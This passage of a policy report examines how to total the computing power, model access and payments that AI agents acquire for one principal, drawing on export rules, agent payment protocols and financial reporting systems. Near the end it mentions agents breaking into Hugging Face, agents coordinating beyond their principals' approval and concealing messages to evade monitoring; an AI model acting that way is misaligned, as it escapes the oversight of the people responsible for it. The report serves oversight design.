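The rule measures capacity supplied to companies from certain countries, whether or not they use it for agents. It does not count anything else that agents acquire, such as money or access to accounts. A Brazilian company with no connection to a restricted country could run 100,000 agents on rented chips and have a total of zero under the rule, while a Chinese company with 800 H100s in Norway would be over the threshold even if it ran no agents.

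The rule may still help with totals indirectly, because it gives foreign data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their customers and to measure how much each group uses. This will not be easy. Customers often share computing resources, and work may move between connected sites, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes. An operator that solves these problems for its Chinese customers could use the same methods for everyone else.

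It is uncertain how long the rule will last. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS impose all of it. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre operator might therefore hesitate to rebuild its customer records for this rule alone.

### What model API providers check

Customers of model API providers don't need to rent chips, so the basic sign-up is light. It usually requires an email address, a payment card and sometimes a phone number. Providers tend to raise an account's spending limit as the customer builds a record of paying bills. This protects the provider from bad debts but doesn't show who the customer is.

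In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a stronger check, *organisation verification*, for API customers who wanted its most advanced models. Someone has to submit a government-issued identity document for the organisation, and at launch each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. The operator in the earlier example split its spending across 55 software identities at no cost. To verify 55 organisations instead, it would need one document from each of about 14 people over a year, or from each of 55 people to verify them all at once.

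That is an obstacle for a small operator, but less so for a company with hundreds of employees. The check also identifies whoever submitted the document, possibly a junior developer, rather than the organisation's owners. Two organisations with the same owner would look unrelated if different employees verified them.

Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where Anthropic does not offer its services, such as China. This condition resembles the ultimate-parent test in the US rule, but its effectiveness depends on how well Anthropic can check who owns its customers.

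Some providers also reserve risky capabilities for customers they know better. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work that its safeguards might otherwise block. Tiered access produces good records of who can use the most dangerous functions. But the tier depends on what a customer wants to do, not on how much it buys, so an operator could run thousands of agents on an ordinary model, doing ordinary tasks, without facing the stricter check.

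### Resellers and model routers

Many customers buy access to a model through an intermediary rather than from its developer. The intermediary may be a large cloud company, which then holds the account and the billing records. It may also be a *reseller*, which buys access in bulk and sells it on, or a *model router* such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers through one account and passes each request to one of them.

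Suppose the operator of the 400 agents spends $10,000 at provider B through a router that buys $2 million of access from B in the same month. B can total the router's purchases but, as with the translation firm's shared API key, can't tell which half a percent of them are the operator's. Even if B checked every direct customer perfectly, it would learn nothing about the operator, who is the router's customer.

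The router may have a fuller record of the operator's purchases than B could. If the operator also uses the router to buy from two of B's rivals, the router records all three sets of purchases under one account. The router is therefore the best place to add up model access for customers that use only one router. How reliable its total is depends on how well it checks its customers, and the total leaves out anything an operator buys through accounts at other routers. Some routers also let customers supply their own API keys, in which case the purchases stay under the customer's own account at each model provider.

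Resellers can also help customers evade checks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train models of their own. It said they gained access through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. These are a provider's claims about its competitors, but they suggest that light account checks do not stop a determined buyer from splitting its purchases. On Anthropic's figures, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would hardly stand out.

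Compute providers have the same problem. Katten list opaque resellers and brokers among the arrangements that can trigger the November 2026 rule, and advise data centres to prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers. A model API provider could put similar terms in its contracts with routers, requiring them to verify their customers to the same standard or to label each request with the customer behind it.

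OpenAI already has a field for such a label. A business that builds on its models can attach a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each end user, to its requests. OpenAI recommends hashing the user's username or email address to make the code, so that OpenAI can recognise repeated misuse by one person without learning who the person is. The identifier would separate the operator's $10,000 from the rest of the router's $2 million. It would not reliably match the same operator at two routers, because one might hash an email address and the other a username. Even if both hashed email addresses in the same way, the operator could sign up with a different address at each.

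## Customer checks at payment providers

An operator can sign up at two model routers with different email addresses, but it still has to pay both. In the earlier example of the 400 agents, cloud A and model API provider B each recorded part of the spending, and only the payment provider recorded the full $55,000. Payment firms also know their customers fairly well. Banks in the United States and many other countries must by law verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and they usually have to identify a company's owners too.

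A card payment passes through several firms that know different things. The *issuer*, the bank that provided the card, knows the customer and sees every purchase on its own cards. If the operator gives each agent a virtual card from the same issuer, that issuer can add up the purchases on all 400 cards with no new technology. If the operator uses cards from ten banks, each bank sees only the purchases on its own cards. The card network sees purchases on all ten banks' cards, but it normally handles card numbers without cardholders' names, so it may not know that the cards belong to the same operator.

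### One purchase, from mandate to record

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 so that an agent could prove it had permission to pay. The proof is a *mandate*, a signed statement of what the agent may buy. An *open* mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to choose, and a *closed* mandate approves one particular purchase. Suppose the translation firm wants its agent to rent a server from cloud A for $150 while nobody is watching. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes roughly these steps for a card payment:

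1. **Mandate.** A manager approves open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. They can limit the seller, the amount and the card. They also contain the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
2. **Order.** The agent assembles the order and A signs it. The agent then signs a closed checkout mandate for A and a closed payment mandate for the payment firms.
3. **Credential.** The agent sends the payment mandates to a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which checks that the payment is within the manager's limits and returns a token that stands in for the card number.
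4. **Authorisation.** The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to A, which checks that the order itself meets the manager's conditions. A's payment processor then checks the payment and, through the card network, asks the issuer to approve it. The message to the issuer may include a signal that an agent is involved, but AP2 does not require one.
5. **Settlement.** The issuer pays A's bank through the network, usually a day or more later. The final charge can differ from the authorised amount, so a total should use settled payments.
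6. **Record.** The processor sends a signed receipt to the agent, the credential provider and, where there is one, the network.

To protect privacy, AP2 shows the items only to A. The payment firms receive the seller's name, the amount, the card's identifier and a hash of A's signed order, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. They can't tell how large the server is, but the hash matches their record to A's exactly, so an analyst could use it to avoid counting the payment and the sale separately. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* suggests that the hash could also be used to retrieve the checkout mandate, but it leaves the method, and any rules on how long firms keep their records, for later.

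### How the schemes mark agents and identify principals

#### Google's AP2

Each order has a different hash, so the hash can't link two purchases. The card's identifier can link them, but AP2's payment mandate has no field for the cardholder's name. The agent's public key would link one agent's purchases as long as the agent keeps the same key. Even the signature on an open mandate may not identify the principal, because AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after the user has approved.

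AP2 requires a running total for any mandate that has a budget. An agent may reuse such a mandate, and whoever checks it must add each purchase to the earlier ones and refuse any that would take the total over the maximum. But AP2 has no rule for adding up spending across mandates, so it would not total the spending of 400 agents that each had their own. AP2 also states payment amounts in cents, while its sample budget reads "1000.00", and an analyst who misread the units would be wrong by a factor of 100.

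Version 0.2 of AP2 came out in April 2026, and about sixty organisations endorsed the protocol at launch, according to Eco, a stablecoin company. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, has taken over the protocol's standardisation. Companies that endorse AP2 don't necessarily accept mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only when both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to its documentation. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so it doesn't yet show which sub-agents belong to which parent.

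#### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish approved agents from other bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its request to the merchant, who checks the signature with the agent's public key. The protocol uses the same web signature standard as Drake's proposal. The signature includes a session identifier and a key identifier, according to Visa's code repository. VentureBeat reports that the agent also indicates whether it is browsing or buying and whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant, and that it can add payment details.

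The key identifier could link an agent's purchases at different merchants, because every merchant checks it against Visa's registry. But if a shopping assistant signs for a million users with one key, the identifier would link all their purchases together. Using a session identifier instead would split one customer's purchases into many small totals. Visa also plans for a "root of trust" that connects a verified consumer or business to the agent and its payment credential, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*. Adding up each customer's purchases would require that connection, which a merchant can't get from the key identifier alone.

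The signatures build on Web Bot Auth, which gives an agent a stable identifier that websites can check. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* calls it the foundation of the company's work with Visa and Mastercard. A website that charges nothing could, in principle, record the same identifier.

*Agentic commerce needs an identity layer*, by the identity company Didit, describes Mastercard's Agent Pay as a combination of registered agents, tokens in place of card numbers, and the consumer's consent. One card can have many tokens, but the card industry already has a code that is the same for all of them, the *payment account reference*. Nobody can use this code to make a payment. It is probably the best linking key in card payments, but it identifies an account rather than a person, so an operator with ten cards would have ten references.

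Visa launched its protocol in October 2025 with twelve partners, including Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. Mastercard's Agent Pay has been live in Australia since January 2026. These announcements show which companies support the schemes, but not what share of agents' purchases goes through them.

#### x402

x402 is a protocol for paying over the web, mainly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Its name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required". When an agent asks for a paid resource, the server replies with the price and a wallet address. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. A *facilitator*, a service that handles payments for sellers, then checks the signature and the balance and settles the payment on a blockchain. The amounts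 can be tiny. The sample payment in the specification from x402 is 10,000 units of the dollar stablecoin USDC, which is one cent.

The basic payment contains the payer's and seller's wallet addresses, the amount, a time limit and a random number that prevents reuse. It does not have to include an agent's identifier or a principal's name, and a person's software can pay the same way. The payer's address is therefore the main candidate for a linking key. Anyone can read it on a public blockchain and add up that wallet's payments without asking a bank. But software can create new wallets for free, so an operator can give each of its 400 agents a different one.

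The facilitator may also receive the web address and description of the resource, so it can know more about the purchase than a card network usually does. However, the second version of x402 lets developers use several facilitators, so each one may see only some of an operator's payments. The blockchain may not show every payment either. Circle, which issues USDC, offers a service that collects small payments and settles only the net amounts in bulk. If a wallet spends $100 and receives $90 between two settlements, the blockchain might show only the $10 difference.

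Some additions could connect a wallet to its principal. One type of x402 payment has a field for a delegator, according to Fireblocks, a digital-asset company. The field could link many agents to the account that authorised them, although that account may be just another wallet. Proof, an identity company, has launched x401, which lets a service ask for evidence of who authorised an agent, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. This evidence would help in adding up what agents acquire only if sellers asked for it and kept it.

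Companies such as Circle and Fireblocks support x402, and AP2's documentation includes an example that uses it, but the records are not yet standard. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a working paper submitted to the IETF in May, describes receipt formats as fragmented and incompatible with each other. In September, another such paper, *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), set out a separate way to pay over the web. An analyst may therefore have to convert several kinds of receipt before adding them up.

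#### Know-your-agent frameworks

*Know your agent* (KYA) is a loose term for checks that connect an agent to a verified person or company and confirm what it may do. The most relevant effort is a collaboration that Visa, Mastercard and the digital payments company Ant International announced on 9 September 2026. RTTNews' *Ant International, Mastercard, Visa Collaborate On Interoperable Know-Your-Agent Framework* (2026) lists its three parts as tracing operators across networks, shared certification requirements and continuous monitoring of transactions. Each agent would be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

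If it works, this could help an analyst link an operator's purchases on all three networks. So far, the companies have only agreed to work towards common principles. Each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Recognising an agent on another network also doesn't reveal how much it has spent there.

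Ant's own protocol, launched in April 2026, is further along. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that ten digital wallets and seven payment companies that serve merchants are taking part in its first phase. The protocol gives each agent a digital identity and a trust rating.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is developing an open alternative called KYA-OS. It records delegation in signed credentials that organisations can check without a prior arrangement between them. Early demonstrations verified both the agent and the human buyer, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). But PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) judged in June that the infrastructure to verify agents and their permissions did not yet exist at scale.

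| Scheme | Possible linking key | Who can read it | What it groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Card or other payment instrument's identifier | Credential provider, network, merchant's processor | Purchases with one payment instrument |
| AP2 | Agent's public key | The same firms and the merchant | One agent's purchases, until it changes its key |
| Visa's protocol | Agent's key identifier | Merchants and the firms that check signatures for them | Everything signed with one key, perhaps for many customers |
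| Card payments in general | Payment account reference | Issuer, network, and merchants and banks that receive it | Purchases on one card account |
| x402 | Payer's wallet address | Seller, facilitator and, after settlement on a public blockchain, anyone | Payments from one wallet |
| Visa, Mastercard and Ant framework | Link to a validated operator | Not settled | One operator's agents on all three networks, if the companies build it |

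### What financial law already adds up

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions in one business day are by or for the same person and together exceed $10,000, it has to report them as one. For example, when ten employees each deposit $1,500 for the same company in one day, the bank reports $15,000. The rule thus counts by principal, as a total for AI agents should. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money is legal.

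The bank has to combine transactions at all its branches, but not those at other banks. A person who deposits $9,000 at each of three banks triggers no cash report, though any of the banks may still report the deposit as suspicious. The rule also doesn't apply to electronic payments, the kind agents make. Even if it did, the operator of the 400 agents wouldn't trigger a report, because $55,000 over a month with 21 business days averages about $2,600 a day.

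The *travel rule* is meant to keep the sender's name from getting lost as money moves between institutions. For most US transfers of $3,000 or more, the sender's bank must pass on the sender's name, address and account number, the amount and date, and any details it has about the recipient. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, extended its version to cryptocurrency companies in 2019, with a threshold of $1,000. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has applied the rule to transfers of any size between these companies.

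This is close to what a delegation chain needs, because each firm passes the principal's name to the next. But the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the transfers, and the operator's agents spend at most $190 each, far below the American threshold. The international standard also exempts card purchases of goods and services if the card number accompanies the payment. When an operator pays from a wallet it controls itself, there is no sending institution to attach a name.

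### How well financial reporting works

US financial institutions filed about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury bureau that collects them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. This suggests that the reporting threshold catches a great deal of ordinary business, though an unopened report may still prove useful in a later case.

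Banks use judgement to decide which alerts warrant a suspicious activity report, and many alerts are false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 US institutions about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed around 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That is roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts, although banks don't always learn what investigators do with a report. The institutions employed 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related compliance.

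In a GAO study of 11 banks, complying with these rules in 2018 cost between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses, and the percentage tended to be higher for smaller banks. Small cloud companies and model routers would probably also face higher costs relative to their size if they had to build similar systems.

The effect on crime is much harder to measure. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the worldwide system intercepts less than 0.1% of criminal funds and costs over a hundred times as much as it recovers. Those estimates use weak data on how much criminal money exists, and seizures don't measure how many crimes the checks deter. Still, this record gives little reason to think that reporting large totals is enough to stop a determined operator.

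False alarms would be a problem for agent totals as well, because dangerous fleets should be rare. Suppose a monitor tracks a million business customers, of whom 100 run fleets that deserve attention. A test that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers would produce about 10,000 false alarms, more than a hundred for each correct one. The monitor could reduce false alarms by comparing payments with cloud and model records before contacting anyone.

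### What payments do not show

A payment record shows the price and the seller, but usually not what the agent bought. A $150 payment to cloud A might be for 50 hours on an advanced chip or for several months of storage. Card records include a four-digit code for the seller's line of business, which can help find technology purchases but doesn't distinguish chips from storage. If the operator buys model access through a router, the record shows the router, not the company whose model the agents used.

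Payment firms see no transaction when agents spend prepaid credits, and free offers may involve no payment at all. If a cloud company gave $300 in credit to each new account and the operator opened one account for each of its 400 agents, the fleet would get $120,000 of computing power, more than twice what it normally spends in a month. Cloud companies often ask for a card before they grant credit, so the card check might still leave a record, but for an amount close to zero.

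Agents can also barter with one another without involving a payment firm. One agent might run a job on its spare chips in return for another agent's unused model credits. Cryptocurrency leaves more evidence than barter does, and the operator may have to buy its first stablecoins from an exchange that checks customers. After that, an agent that earns stablecoins by selling services could pay for servers without going back to the exchange.

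Theft distorts totals the most. A payment with a stolen card counts towards the victim's total, as does usage on a stolen API key. When an agent breaks into a computer, there may be no payment to count, only a higher electricity bill for the owner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't pay for access to its systems, so no payment total would have revealed the attack.

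## Linking agents and accounts to a single group

The formula for the total requires the analyst to know who belongs to the linked group. In practice, the analyst starts with account numbers, card references and agent identifiers from many providers and has to work out which of them belong together. One wrong link moves everything an account has acquired into the wrong total.

### What counts as one group

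One method is to link two accounts whenever there is evidence that they belong together, and to treat all accounts connected by a chain of links as one group. This is simple, but a single mistaken link can join two large groups. If a freelance programmer uses the same card for a month to pay a bank's cloud bill and a game studio's, all of the bank's and the studio's accounts end up in one group.

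The other method starts from one person or company and collects everything it controls. Groups can then overlap. US futures regulators generally count an entire position towards anyone who owns at least 10% of it, so the position of a company with ten equal owners can appear in ten totals. This works for checking each owner against a limit, but adding the ten totals together would count the company's position ten times.

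### Evidence for a link

The best evidence for linking accounts at two providers is that both have verified the same principal, which requires both to have recorded the same official number, such as a tax number. An operator can prevent this match by opening each account through a different company or with a stolen identity. Even a genuine number may not identify only one customer. The CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Reporting Scenarios* (2026), guidance for US brokers on reporting their customers, includes a case in which a person and several trusts use the same social security number.

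An analyst can use common ownership to connect companies with different identifiers, but needs to know the owners and choose a cut-off. The CFTC uses 10%, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) presumes control at 25%, and Anthropic's terms exclude companies more than 50% owned from places it does not serve. If an investor owns 30% of one firm and 15% of another, the CFTC's cut-off links the investor to both, the SEC's to only the first, and Anthropic's to neither.

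Ownership percentages can also be a poor measure of control. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the translation firm. Multiplying the two gives her 24% of the firm, just under the SEC's cut-off, but she controls the holding company and therefore directs 40% of the firm's votes. Other people control companies through contracts or loans without owning any part of them. Conversely, an investment fund may own a quarter of each of forty start-ups and run none of them.

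A delegation chain links agents if each has a signed record that leads back to the same principal. The chain breaks when an agent opens a new account elsewhere, and it groups unrelated customers together if a deployer's name is at the top. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time. An agent that keeps buying after its permission expires would no longer have a valid chain. The analyst should still count those purchases towards the original principal's group, but mark them as unauthorised.

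Shared cards, wallets, API keys and network addresses can reveal that accounts are linked without an identity check. Careful operators avoid such sharing, which is also common among innocent customers. An accountant may pay several clients' bills with one card, and tenants of an office building may use one internet connection. Cloud companies also reassign network addresses from one customer to the next, so links of this kind need start and end dates.

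Coordinated behaviour is the weakest evidence on its own. Accounts that split a list of tasks between them without overlap may well have one operator, even if they share no name or card. To detect this, an analyst needs detailed records with accurate times and must know how unrelated customers normally behave. Ramil and colleagues also propose a behavioural fingerprint, a profile of how an agent performs over time, to detect whether somebody has secretly replaced its model. This fingerprint is weak evidence of ownership, because a popular shopping assistant will behave much the same for many unrelated customers.

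Several weak signs can together make a convincing case that accounts have a common operator. Anthropic said that the fraudulent accounts in one of the campaigns it reported in February 2026 had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, but all three together are hard to explain unless the same operator was behind the accounts.

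### How US regulators add up a trader's accounts

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trader can use many brokers, and each broker sees only the trades that go through it.

#### Futures positions

The CFTC limits how many futures contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities. Brokers report large positions to the agency every day and identify who owns and controls the accounts, so its staff can check each trader's total against the limit.

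The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) generally requires a person to combine positions when the person controls the trading, owns at least 10%, or acts with somebody else under an express or implied agreement. An earlier version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation of positions* (2003), treated people with such an agreement as a single individual.

The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* reports that the CFTC has since added a ground for aggregation that depends on behaviour, "substantially identical" trading. It applies to anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts or funds that follow nearly the same strategy, but not to strangers who happen to trade alike.

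Owners can also ask for an exemption. CME Group's *Position Limits* explains that to get one for contracts on its exchanges, they must meet the CFTC's conditions and file a notice. For companies with a common owner, the conditions include separate trading systems, separate staff for trading decisions and written procedures that keep each company from learning what the other trades. An owner can therefore hold a large stake in a company without having all of the company's positions count toward the owner's total.

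#### The SEC's large trader identifier

Rule 13h-1, which the SEC adopted in 2011, covers US-listed shares and options. The procedure, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.13h–1* (2012), has five steps:

1. The trader adds up its trades at all its brokers. It has to register if they reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month.
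2. It files a form that lists its brokers, and the SEC assigns it a large trader identifier (LTID).
3. It gives the LTID to each broker and says which accounts it covers.
4. The brokers store the LTID with every trade in those accounts, along with the time, price and quantity. The records must be available the next morning.
5. When the SEC requests the records, it can add up all the trades that have the same LTID.

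Under the SEC's Rule 13h-1, purchases and sales are added together, so a trader that buys 1.2 million shares and sells 900,000 on the same day has traded 2.1 million and must register. Trades employees make in their jobs count as the employer's, much as an AI agent's purchases should count as its principal's. A parent company can register for everything it controls. Mondaq's *SEC Release Adopts New Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H* notes that parent-level registration gives the SEC less detail on individual traders but a fuller picture of what companies under common control do.

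The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017) explains that a large trader identification number (LTID) has an eight-digit root assigned by the SEC and a four-digit suffix that the trader may use to distinguish parts of its business. An operator of AI agents could have one root for all its agents and a suffix for each fleet. However, the LTID attaches to accounts. If two large traders share an account, each trade in it carries both numbers, and an analyst who adds the two traders' totals will count that trade twice.

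The weak point is that traders have to identify themselves. A broker must watch for large traders that haven't registered, but only has to consider trades made through its own firm. A trader that does $8 million a day at each of three brokers trades $24 million in total, but none of the brokers has reason to suspect that it is a large trader. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, found in *Large Trader Reporting* that some firms did not monitor for unregistered large traders at all.

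When a broker finds an unidentified large trader, it assigns the trader a temporary number that begins with "ULT". Each broker chooses its own numbers, so ULT00001 may be a pension fund at one broker and a hedge fund at another. Matching on that number alone would merge the two traders' records. To prevent this, brokers also have to keep the trader's name, address and tax number.

The rule is still in force. In *The Large Trader Rule*, a guide for clients of the broker Schwab, Daniel (2026) tells traders that they must register if they reach the thresholds. The thresholds have not changed since 2011, and in *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds*, Khan (2026) asks the SEC to adjust them as the market grows. By his figures, daily volume rose from 7.8 billion shares in 2011 to 19.4 billion in 2026, so the daily threshold of 2 million shares fell from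 about 0.026% of the market to 0.010%. His dollar figures are less convincing, because they imply an average share price of only $4 to $6. A fixed limit on agents' computing power would probably go out of date faster, since chips improve every year.

#### Linking customers who have not registered

The SEC also has a system that does not depend on traders coming forward. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects orders and trades from all US stock and options exchanges and their brokers. According to a 2020 SEC order, each broker uses a common tool to turn a customer's social security number into a coded value. A separate part of the CAT turns that value into an identifier that is the same for that customer at every broker, and it never shares this identifier with the brokers.

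This system is closer to what a monitor of AI agents would need, but it was slow and expensive to build. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says the agency ordered it in 2012 and the exchanges declared it complete in July 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that later changes cut projected annual costs by more than $100 million. On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the system from the 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies that own it.

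#### The legal entity identifier

Each country issues its own tax numbers, so a cloud company in Norway and another in Brazil may hold different numbers for the same customer. The *legal entity identifier* (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation worldwide. Accredited issuers check each applicant against official registers, and anyone can look up the resulting record for free. The record also names the company's direct and ultimate parents, if they include it in their consolidated accounts.

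An SEC order in the Federal Register lists the LEI among the customer details the CAT was designed to collect. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individuals' names and addresses, but brokers still had to report a customer's LEI if the customer had one, according to Mondaq's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information In CAT Reporting* (2025).

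An LEI could link what a company's agents acquire at every provider that asks for one, and the parent records could connect the company to its subsidiaries. These records would not show that an operator personally owns two companies, because neither has a parent company to name. They also tend to omit minority stakes, since parents usually consolidate only companies they control. Many small firms have never needed an LEI, and ordinary consumers can't get one.

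### Where the comparison breaks down

Large traders are few and tend to last for years, while an agent may exist for ten minutes. The main difficulty arises when agents open new accounts faster than anyone can find out whose they are. The number of records is a lesser obstacle. The plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) allowed for more than 58 billion records a day, and actual volumes have been higher. A large trader identification number (LTID) also identifies the trader, not each order, so a fleet of 400 agents would need only one LTID.

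Brokers need a licence, and traders normally can't reach a US exchange without a broker, so the SEC can require every broker to keep the same records and punish those that don't. But anyone with a few servers can rent them out, and a small model router may not know that a reporting rule exists.

Securities regulators also have standard units. A share of a particular stock is the same at every broker, and securities are priced in dollars. Options were still difficult to value. The SEC first valued them by the shares they covered, then later let traders use the price paid for the option, which is usually much lower. Some traders who had registered under the old method no longer met the threshold. Computing power, tokens and access rights have far less in common than shares and options do.

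### Agents that coordinate without their principals

Grouping agents by owner gives the wrong group when agents of different principals work together without being told to. Reid and colleagues include such cooperation among the failures that concern them, describing populations of agents that gain collective capabilities no principal approved. They also note that when several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, no single organisation can control the whole environment.

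Suppose thirty unrelated companies each have an agent with a monthly budget of $2,000. The agents meet on a public message board and divide up a large computing job. Each spends $300 on its part and passes the results to the others.

| Way of grouping | Result |
|---|---|
| By owner | Thirty groups that each spent $2,000 |
| By coordination, counting only the joint job | One group that spent $9,000 |
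| By coordination, counting everything the agents bought | One group that spent $60,000 |

Nothing in the owners' totals looks unusual, and the $60,000 figure includes $51,000 of ordinary purchases. The remaining $9,000 is the most informative number, but to calculate it the analyst needs to know what each purchase was for. The analyst can learn this only from the thirty deployers' logs, and each log may contain only one agent's side of the conversation.

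The best evidence of coordination is something that passed between the agents, such as messages, credentials or model credits. Buying at the same time is poor evidence, because a price alert like the one in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation could make agents at fifty unrelated companies order at once. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way. It also mentions the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and destabilised the market. Such programs affect each other through prices, but nobody can use their combined resources for a single purpose. It therefore makes more sense to record simultaneous buying of this kind as a surge in demand than to treat the buyers as a group.

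Agents can also hide their coordination. Reid and colleagues mention agents that evade monitoring by concealing messages in ordinary-looking content. Searching the logs for open discussion would miss these messages.

The CFTC's agreement test applies to agreements between persons. The thirty companies have not agreed to anything, and it is unclear whether the law would treat a deal between their agents as a deal between the companies, so the test does not settle whether they count as one group. An analyst should therefore keep two totals, one by ownership to show who is responsible for which purchases, and one by coordination to show which resources are being used together. Adding the two totals would count the same purchases twice.

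The two can differ even when there is only one principal. OpenAI ran every agent on the message board before the Hugging Face break-in, but not all of them joined the attack. If the agents belonged to thirty different companies, a sensible response to a large coordination total would be to tell each company what its agent is doing, since each company can stop its own agent.

### Exact and probabilistic matching

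*Exact matching* links two records if a chosen field, such as a tax number, is identical in both. It is easy to explain and check. But it misses a match if one provider mistyped the number, and it can't work if the providers didn't collect the same field. In explaining why regulators struggled to combine market records before the CAT, the SEC's concept release says that some sources had no key field in common and others had one that was too imprecise.

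*Probabilistic matching* weighs several imperfect clues instead. The standard method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, gives each field a weight:

weight = log₂(m / u)

Here *m* is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same customer, and *u* is the probability that it agrees when they don't. The analyst adds the weights of the fields that agree, subtracts a penalty for each one that disagrees, and links pairs that score above a cut-off.

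Suppose cloud A and model API provider B each have 10,000 customers, and 3,000 customers use both. Of the 100 million possible pairs of records, only 3,000 are correct. If addresses agree in 80% of the correct pairs and in one in 10,000 of the others, an address match has a weight of about 13. Matching on addresses alone finds 2,400 correct pairs but also about 10,000 wrong ones, so only 19% of the matches are correct. A match is more likely to be right than wrong only if its score is above about 15.

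The analyst can then add the phone number, which agrees in half of the correct pairs and in one in 1,000 of the wrong ones, for a weight of about 9. Requiring both fields to agree leaves 1,200 correct pairs and 10 wrong ones, so 99% of the remaining pairs are correct. However, the analyst misses the other 1,800 correct pairs.

Even the 99% assumes that the two clues are independent, and they may not be. Small companies in a serviced office share an address and often the reception's phone number. If a fifth of the 10,000 wrong pairs share both, the rule links 2,000 unrelated pairs of customers and its accuracy drops to about 38%.

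### A false split and a false merge

A *false split* puts one group's records into two or more groups, and a *false merge* puts unrelated customers into one group. Suppose a monitor investigates any group that spends more than $50,000 in a month. The operator of the 400 agents spends $45,000 at A through its main company and $10,000 at B through a subsidiary. An architect who uses A and a game studio that uses B are unrelated, but rent rooms in the same serviced office.

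| Account | Monthly spending | Tax number | Address | True owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | $45,000 | 111 | Mill Road | Operator |
| B-1 | $10,000 | 222 | Quay Street | Operator |
| A-2 | $28,000 | 333 | Park House | Architect |
| B-2 | $24,000 | 444 | Park House | Game studio |

The analyst gets a different answer from each matching rule:

| Matching rule | Groups found | Over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
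| Same tax number | $45,000; $10,000; $28,000; $24,000 | None |
| Same address | $45,000; $10,000; $52,000 | The architect and the game studio |
| Same verified owner | $55,000; $28,000; $24,000 | The operator |

Matching by tax number splits the operator into two groups, so it goes undetected. Matching by address also misses the operator, and it wrongly flags two innocent firms. The groups total $107,000 under all three rules, so comparing that total with the providers' sales would not reveal either error.

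The analyst can limit the damage by calculating the total twice, once with only strong links and once with every plausible link. If a shared payment card leads the analyst to suspect that the operator owns both A-1 and B-1, the operator's total is between $45,000 and $55,000. A range that includes the threshold is a good reason to ask who owns the accounts, but not to cut them off.

### Checks and appeals

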